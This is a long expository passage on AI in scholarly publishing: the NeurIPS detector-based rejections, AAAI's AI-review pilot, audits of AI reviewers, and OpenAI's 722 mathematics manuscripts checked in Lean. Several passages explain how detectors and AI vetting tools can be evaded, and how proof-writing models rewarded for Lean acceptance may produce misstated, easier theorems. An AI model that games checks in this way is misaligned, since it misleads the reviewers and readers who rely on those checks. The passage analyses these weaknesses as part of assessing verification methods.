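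The AI-detection software gave 273 of the 969 submissions a score of 100%. The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences might be enough to get a long window of text flagged, so they tried shorter windows. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the software less text to judge. Ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test all scored 100% with the default windows. With windows of about 100 words, seven scored at least 90%, and with 50-word windows none did. The chairs chose 100 words, which cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

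They also tested for false positives. None of the 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a pre-ChatGPT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, scored as high as 50% with the default windows. They then took a 100-word passage from each of ten such papers and had GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading, heavy line editing or translation, but it did flag text that the model had generated from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage when the model wrote 20% or less of it.

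The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Additional evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Reject | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, one or more scoring this high, or another rejected paper | Reject | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Reject | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Ask for evidence of human work | 123 |

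The first three groups add up to 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal.

### Was the detector good enough for this?

One rejected author complained that nobody had calibrated the detector for this purpose. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%. These are below the 80% that put a paper at risk of rejection on its score alone, but the higher ones would have led to rejection if the authors had declared no AI use. Pangram may have been wrong about those papers, or the chairs may have used AI on them. The author's point was that nobody can tell which from the score.

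Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes the wider dispute, in which critics called the reasoning circular. Nobody knows how the 969 submissions were written, so nobody can calculate the detector's error rate on them. The chairs relied on papers from 2022, but researchers in 2026 have read a lot of AI text and may have picked up some of its habits. Many also use AI for permitted copy-editing, which the chairs tested on only ten passages. They found no false positives, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

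The 159 older papers are better evidence. None of them was flagged, so the true rate of scores above 50% is unlikely to exceed about 2% for papers of that kind. Most of the rejections also required a much higher score on shorter windows. Most of the 178 papers therefore probably broke the rule, but a few may not have, and their authors had no ordinary way to prove that they had followed it.

Independent tests also favour Pangram over its competitors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) audited four detectors. According to Chicago Booth's summary, the researchers propose that an institution set a limit on false positives, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors under it. Only Pangram performed well enough for policy use on text from all four language models they tried. The researchers recommend regular audits because new models and rewriting tools keep changing the results.

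Authors determined to cheat can still evade a detector that has few false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages that a model wrote in a particular author's style, using samples of that author's writing. Pangram missed 10.1% of them. An author who can run the detector could keep regenerating a passage until it passes, which would take about ten attempts at that rate.

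NeurIPS gave authors of 123 borderline papers until 15 June 2026 to show that AI had added nothing of substance. It asked for an online version history, with one version from before the AI edits and one from just after, and an analysis of the changes. It would consider other evidence, but someone who had written offline and overwritten each draft would have struggled to comply. NeurIPS repeated the figures of 178 and 123 in its June newsletter without giving any outcomes, and did not mention the appeals in its October newsletter. The results would be valuable because comparing Pangram's scores with authors' drafts is the closest thing to a direct test of the detector on real submissions.

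### Why a detector cannot tell whether a paper is right

An AI-text detector measures features of a paper's wording and does not check its experiments, proofs or data. If a researcher wrote up all 50 chance findings from the health-survey example by hand, the detector could score them as 0% AI-written. It could score a correct result as 100% AI-written if a chatbot had written it up.

The detection score is somewhat informative about quality on average. At ICLR, Pangram found that papers with more AI text received lower review scores. As at *Organization Science*, this may be because weaker researchers use AI more heavily, rather than because AI makes papers worse. If stronger researchers also begin to draft with AI, the score will become a weaker indicator of quality.

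The NeurIPS chairs have the best argument for checking who wrote a paper regardless of its quality. In a position paper, the reasoning is the contribution, and authors who wrote it themselves have presumably thought it through. The argument is weaker for an experimental paper, whose value is in its data. The argument also depends on authors being unable to pass off AI text as their own.

Relying on authors to declare their AI use has not worked well elsewhere. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three requests in two months to review papers that Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three came from reputable journals that required disclosure, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. The editors said they would do nothing. Munger's proposal to reject such papers for being bad avoids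 arguments about detectors, but someone must first read each paper closely enough to judge its quality.

ICLR's reference check came closer to verifying whether a claim is true, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. An author whom ICLR wrongly accuses can settle the matter by producing the paper. But a paper whose references all exist can still report false results, and an author can pass the check by having a model with web access look up each reference before submitting.

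A human-written review does not mean that someone has checked the paper properly, either. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the organisers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find some of the flaws. In their survey, 54% of respondents supported some trial of openly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, an approach the AAAI conference had already tried.

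## The AAAI trial of AI reviewers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) openly used AI to review papers for its 2026 conference, while other conferences were trying to catch reviewers who used it in secret. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, from 75,000 authors, according to Verma. The organisers nearly tripled the reviewing committee, to about 28,000 people. After removing submissions that broke rules such as those on length and anonymity, they sent 22,977 papers to full review. Each paper received one AI review, labelled as such.

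The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. In the first phase, each paper also had at least two human reviews, and senior committee members read all the reviews before deciding which papers to reject early. The surviving papers received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to every review, including the AI one. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, AI also summarised the reviewers' discussions.

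Human reviewers had 20 days in August 2025 to finish the first phase. The AI system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

### How the system wrote a review

The organisers found that simply asking a chatbot to review a paper gave poor results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system they built instead, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Software first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model misread mathematical notation when given only the PDF.

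GPT-5 then checked the paper in five stages: whether the evidence supported the main claim, whether the writing was clear, whether the experiments were adequate, whether the equations and proofs were correct, and how the work compared with earlier publications. It could run code to test calculations and could search the web for related papers, but it was instructed to ignore preprints, so it could miss the newest competing work. Finally, it drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

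The team read a sample of the early output before letting the system finish. A second model flagged reviews that might reveal an author's identity or show bias, and people inspected those. The team also checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table leaves out the smallest of the six advantages.

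| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of their own | 0.22 worse |
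| Keeping minor issues in proportion | 0.38 worse |

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews misjudged how new or important a paper was.

Respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors gave AI reviews higher marks than committee members did, and may have resented these reviews less because they carried no score. That cannot be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

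The pilot cannot show whether AI reviews improved AAAI's decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, while 56% said it had not.

### How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference. They had a model insert one flaw into each of 783 copies, then checked whether the review caught it. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. It did best on technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on flaws in how a paper presented its significance, at 45%. They did not measure how often the system reported flaws that were not there.

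Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured the detection and false positive rates of twelve AI reviewers. They planted 357 errors, including wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations, in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They then gave the reviewers both the altered and unaltered copies. The highest detection rate was 81%, achieved on the machine-learning papers by GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Two small models that their developers had trained on conference reviews caught less than 3% of the errors. The false positive rate was below 10% for most systems.

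The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A journal that permits "AI review" without specifying the model could therefore get anything from a useful check to almost none.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, because a reviewer must read the cited paper to know that an author has misrepresented it. The team's system, Skepthical, downloads cited papers and checks the claims made about them. It caught 47% of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. The team froze Skepthical before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers.

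Human reviewers may not do better on errors like these. Almost all of those in the earlier conference experiment missed its planted flaw, although a single flaw is limited evidence.

### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Many criticisms in a real review are matters of judgement, unlike planted errors, which have a known answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied ICML, recruited 45 scientists to judge criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers worked from the pre-review version of each manuscript, along with any supplementary files and code.

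The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

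| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were rated more significant. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by more than chance could easily explain. The significance ratings measure how much a criticism matters to the paper, so they don't contradict the AAAI complaint that AI misjudges how much a paper matters to its field.

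The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers somewhat. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas people averaged about nine. Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap, but a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the trivial ones, which raises the average rating. Unlike the journal referees, the AI reviewers were also told to support each point with quotations. Significance was also the hardest quality to rate, as two scientists rating the same criticisms agreed on it 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

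The scientists' comments explain many of the AI reviewers' mistakes. Sometimes a model applied a general standard that the field does not use. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but the expert said this material normally stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory. Other times a model missed something in the manuscript. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

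AI reviewers did better on laborious checks, such as reading an author's code. GPT-5.2 compared the code behind one physics paper with its equations and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

Newer models may have closed the gap in correctness. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with those by well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 manuscripts for a Harvard service that helps authors before submission. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. GPT-5.5, judging with access to the manuscripts, preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human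 experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and also usually preferred the AI reviews.

Most of those verdicts came from an AI judge, which may share the AI reviewer's blind spots even though a different company made it. King and Worthington tested one possible bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. They cite two studies with opposite results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 *BMJ Open* articles. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

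### Why shared blind spots matter

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because different people notice different problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. These were 3.1% of pairs when both reviewers were people and 21.0% when both were AI, even though the AI reviewers ran on models from three companies.

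The sevenfold gap overstates the difference, because longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. Two people with nine criticisms each produce 81 pairs. If 3.1% of those match, that is about 2.5 matches, or roughly a quarter of each list. Two AI reviewers with four criticisms each produce 16 pairs. If 21.0% of those match, that is about 3.4 matches, or most of each list. By this rough estimate, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as people do.

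Adding one AI reviewer to a panel reduces the variety of criticisms only slightly. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, about as many as another human reviewer did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3% of the points in a human review, so replacing the whole panel with AI would lose more than half of them.

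Suppose each reviewer, human or AI, misses a particular serious flaw 40% of the time. Assume people miss flaws independently of one another and of the AI, but all AI reviewers miss the same ones.

| Reviewers | Flawed papers that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three people | 64 |
| Two people and one AI | 64 |
| One person and two AIs | 160 |
| Three AIs | 400 |

Making the AI better would not fully solve this. If each AI reviewer missed only 20% of flaws, but always the same 20%, three of them would still let 200 through, about three times as many as three people would. The actual differences would be smaller, because real AI reviewers miss only some of the same flaws and people share some blind spots too.

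*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about bias. Human reviewers have different prejudices, which partly cancel out across a panel, whereas models trained on similar data tend to err in the same direction. If many journals used the same model, authors could not escape its mistakes by submitting elsewhere, and it would probably miss the same flaw again at the next journal.

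Human reviews may already be becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used AI to extract the problems that conference reviewers raised, then measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of problems on the shorter list that were also on the other. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, though these figures are not comparable with the 3.1% and 21.0% above. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12.

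In the same two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. Similar wording could make two reviews seem to raise the same problem, but when Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one point. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a chatbot and written them up themselves, which a detector would not flag.

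### Other live trials

At its 2025 conference, ICLR used AI to try to improve human reviews, giving feedback on more than 20,000 chosen at random. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software checked each comment for problems an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the software did not edit their reviews.

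Kim, Deng and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had changed found them more informative. This is better evidence than AAAI's survey because the feedback was assigned at random. But it is evidence only about quality, since the software gave reviewers more work and saved them none.

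The medical journal *NEJM AI* has a fast track that combines human and AI review to assess selected papers within seven days, according to Scalene (2025), a newsletter on AI and peer review. Because the editors choose the papers, seven days may not be achievable for ordinary submissions. Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that the use of AI in reviewing will accelerate rapidly.

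### Catching errors, sorting and deciding

*Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that a journal whose reviewers have no spare time must accept longer delays or lower its standards. AI review relieves that pressure only if it takes over work that people now do. AAAI's pilot added an AI reviewer to every paper but removed no human reviewers, so the conference still needed its committee of about 28,000.

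The evidence for AI reviewers is strongest on catching errors. For under a dollar, one can check equations, numbers and code that most people never check. Authors could run one before submitting, and journals could return faulty manuscripts before looking for reviewers. A clean report would not mean that a paper is sound. According to Scalene, when one checker was run on published AI papers, 83% of the mistakes it reported were real, but it found only 60% of the mistakes planted to test it.

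Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would save more time. For 1,000 manuscripts, journals would need 1,000 fewer human reports and, if reviewers accept 22% of invitations, about 4,500 fewer invitations. The 45-scientist study suggests that this would reduce variety only slightly, but its papers had all been published in selective journals, so it provides less evidence about weak submissions. A randomised trial could test the replacement directly by comparing papers reviewed by three humans with papers reviewed by two humans and an AI.

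AI reviewers would help less with the formulaic health-survey papers because, like human reviewers, they cannot see the comparisons an author discarded. With web search, they could at least find earlier papers on the same exposure and outcome.

Sorting papers by importance is harder and riskier than sorting them by error. An editor who gave human reviewers only the papers that an AI ranked highest would be relying on its judgement of novelty and significance, where AAAI's system was weakest in both the survey comments and the planted-flaw test. If the AI instead makes a specific complaint about an equation, the editor can check it in minutes.

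Verma tested whether models could decide which papers to accept. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Four of the models recommended accepting nearly all the papers, and the other two, including the GPT-5 model that AAAI used, recommended about two-thirds. Verma had not told the models how selective to be, so a journal might get better results by asking a model to rank papers, but it would then need evidence that the model ranks them well.

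Human decisions are a poor standard for judging AI reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount. A model could therefore disagree with a conference's decisions without being worse than its reviewers.

If a model decided alone, some authors would also try to fool it. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports tests in which AI vetting tools were easy to mislead. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving papers, but argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

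## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Specialists had failed to solve some of these problems for decades, so nobody could dismiss the papers as trivial, and there were too many to read quickly. But unlike researchers in most other fields, mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof if it is written in a suitable programming language.

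### How OpenAI produced them

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. At those prices, the 372 results would have cost $37,000 to $372,000, not counting failed attempts.

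OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a much thinner region. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

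The volume had grown quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the ten manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then wrote a machine-checkable version of each proof. By 21 September a newer model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Only about 45% of the papers in the October release came with any machine-checkable code.

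OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so no journal editor had to find referees for them. With two referees per paper, journals would have needed 1,444 reports. At ScholarOne's acceptance rate for review invitations, that would take about 6,600 invitations. Reading the papers would be more work than finding referees. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each paper, checking all 722 once would take about 30 years of full-time work.

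### Checking a proof by computer

Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows logically from earlier ones. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they use.

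This is a much stronger check than an AI-text detector. Lean accepts or rejects a proof on its logic, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. It would also have exposed the sign error behind OpenAI's first withdrawals. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three papers on 7 October because the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

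Lean also removes the problem of discarded tests, which made the health-survey papers hard to judge, because a correct proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI did not explain its procedure. Without that explanation it is hard to judge how capable the model is, but readers can still tell whether a checked theorem is true.

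Failed attempts do matter for papers without a machine-checked proof. The model did not produce a publishable result on more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. Nobody knows how often it wrote a convincing but wrong proof that OpenAI failed to notice, but if that happened on 1% as many problems, about 36 of the 372 results would be wrong, or roughly one in ten.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

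Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the author typed in, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer who writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" writes a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

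That mistake makes the statement false, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail and probably find out why. However, Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false. An author could then announce a machine-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem whose only counterexamples contain zeros.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 101 and 103. Suppose an author states it in Lean like this:

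*For every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q ≤ 2.*

This subtly misstates the conjecture, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. For N = 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 109 satisfy the statement because Lean calculates 101 − 109 as 0, which is no more than 2. The same trick works for every N, so the proof needs only the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would accept it, and the paper could truthfully say that Lean had checked the proof. Adding the condition that p is greater than q restores the real conjecture, and the proof no longer works.

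Models that write proofs may be especially prone to this kind of mistake. If training rewards a model for code that Lean accepts, it also rewards statements that are easier than the author intended. A person therefore has to read the statement, and the work involved varies enormously:

| Theorem | Lean code behind the statement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the zeta function | 9 lines, using Mathlib's definition of the function |
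| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines |

The last two are long because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. The proof of the classification, announced by the company Axiom, uses an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a complete list, because leaving out a group or defining one wrongly would usually make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The same reasoning would not have revealed the twin prime mistake.

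Buzzard also found that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

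One remedy is to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof to promote. *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of open problems written in Lean, invites people to report and correct statements that don't match the original problems. An author who proves a statement from the collection exactly as written cannot have adjusted it to suit the proof. This works for famous open problems but not for a theorem nobody had thought of before.

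### What the proof assumes

Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", and the code will still compile, with a warning. They can also add their own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians can expose both in seconds by asking Lean to list every axiom a proof depends on. An assumption written into the theorem itself is easier to miss. A proof of "if A, then B" is valid even if nobody has proved A, and a paper's abstract may mention only B.

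Unproved assumptions matter more when hundreds of papers are released together, because the papers cite one another. OpenAI's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release. If each paper had a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, a paper that depended on two others would have about a 14% chance of failing. The sign error spread this way, from one paper to two others.

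The code must also run on someone else's computer. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises authors to package their code as a project that records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that others can compile it independently. Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. Compiling the proof required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in isolation, since AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

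Finally, the kernel can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of a soundness bug, the kind that can let Lean accept a false proof. Running the code through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, but it does not help with a wrong statement, because both checkers would accept it.

### Who read the papers

Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs a day after the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, tried to read its proof that night. She found many of the citations irrelevant, and parts of the argument so unclear that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the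 construction did, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. She also concluded that the proof used an entirely new kind of code and that people had a lot to learn from it.

Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta function result was closer to being verified than most, since its statement is short and someone had already replicated the Lean check. Buzzard wrote on 12 November, five weeks after the release, that people had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers. Buzzard had no reason to think any would fail. Nobody had got round to running them, even though they take far less work than reading the proofs.

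People or models found some mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a Cornell University mathematician, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. An OpenAI spokesperson described the process as iterative and said the company would fix mistakes or withdraw papers it could not fix, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Withdrawing a paper within a day is much faster than the median of 480 days at Hindawi, but OpenAI had little reason to delay, as it had no journal's indexing to protect and did not need to establish whether anyone had cheated.

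The easiest way to reduce referees' reading is to have authors supply a machine-checked proof. Taylor (2026), a mathematician who does this for their own papers, says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do the same, and gives instructions. A journal that required Lean code would still need a referee to read the statement and assumptions, but not every line of the argument. In some fields the requirement would be impractical for now, because Mathlib lacks the basic definitions.

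Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed effort to put the whole subject into Lean would probably do lasting damage. If an AI-written definition is slightly wrong, every later theorem that uses it will be about the wrong object, and Lean's kernel will not detect the error. Kim Morrison, one of the post's seven authors, has launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, according to Lean's website.

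### Understanding and credit

Referees also judge whether a result is worth publishing, and Lean cannot help with that. Most of the papers in OpenAI's release address problems that people had already posed and tried to solve, so mathematicians had largely settled the problems' importance in advance. An editor has no such guide when a new theorem concerns a new definition. A computer could generate millions of fully checked theorems that nobody wants, and they would still take up editors' time.

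Mathematicians had begun to object before the October release. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, when solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding the mathematics behind it.

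More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any individual could fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to work together to interpret AI proofs, as they have with difficult human ones.

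The day after the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson says the idea that AI companies should leave open problems alone is untenable, because anyone may try to solve them and no one could enforce a ban. But Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding central, and expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them.

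How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what a reader needs. A computer scientist who only wants to know whether the Unique Games Conjecture is true can rely on a checked proof, but someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs a readable explanation. Moshkovitz's account suggests that OpenAI's papers often lack one. OpenAI has promised to improve the writing and citations in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

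The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, addresses the use of AI in research and reserves credit for humans. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes it as a set of proposed rules to stop AI overpowering people in mathematics. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

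The dispute matters in practice to journals, which need someone to answer questions about a paper and correct it. A company can do that, as OpenAI did in October, but a model cannot take responsibility for a mistake. Individual authors are still working out what to declare. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes opening every new paper in two arXiv subject categories during one week in September to check for a statement on AI use, and contacting some authors about reporting their methods properly. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to the same Quanta article.

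### Research without a proof checker

Better AI models can make mathematics papers easier to check, because the model that finds a proof can also write it in Lean, but in experimental fields they mostly make papers more convincing. A journal can rerun an author's code, but no program can confirm that a tumour image came from a real mouse or that an author reported every comparison. Even in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers, a rerun does not show whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim.

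In a small trial in 2025, fully AI-written research went through ordinary peer review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that proposed hypotheses, wrote code, ran experiments and drafted papers. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, which had 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

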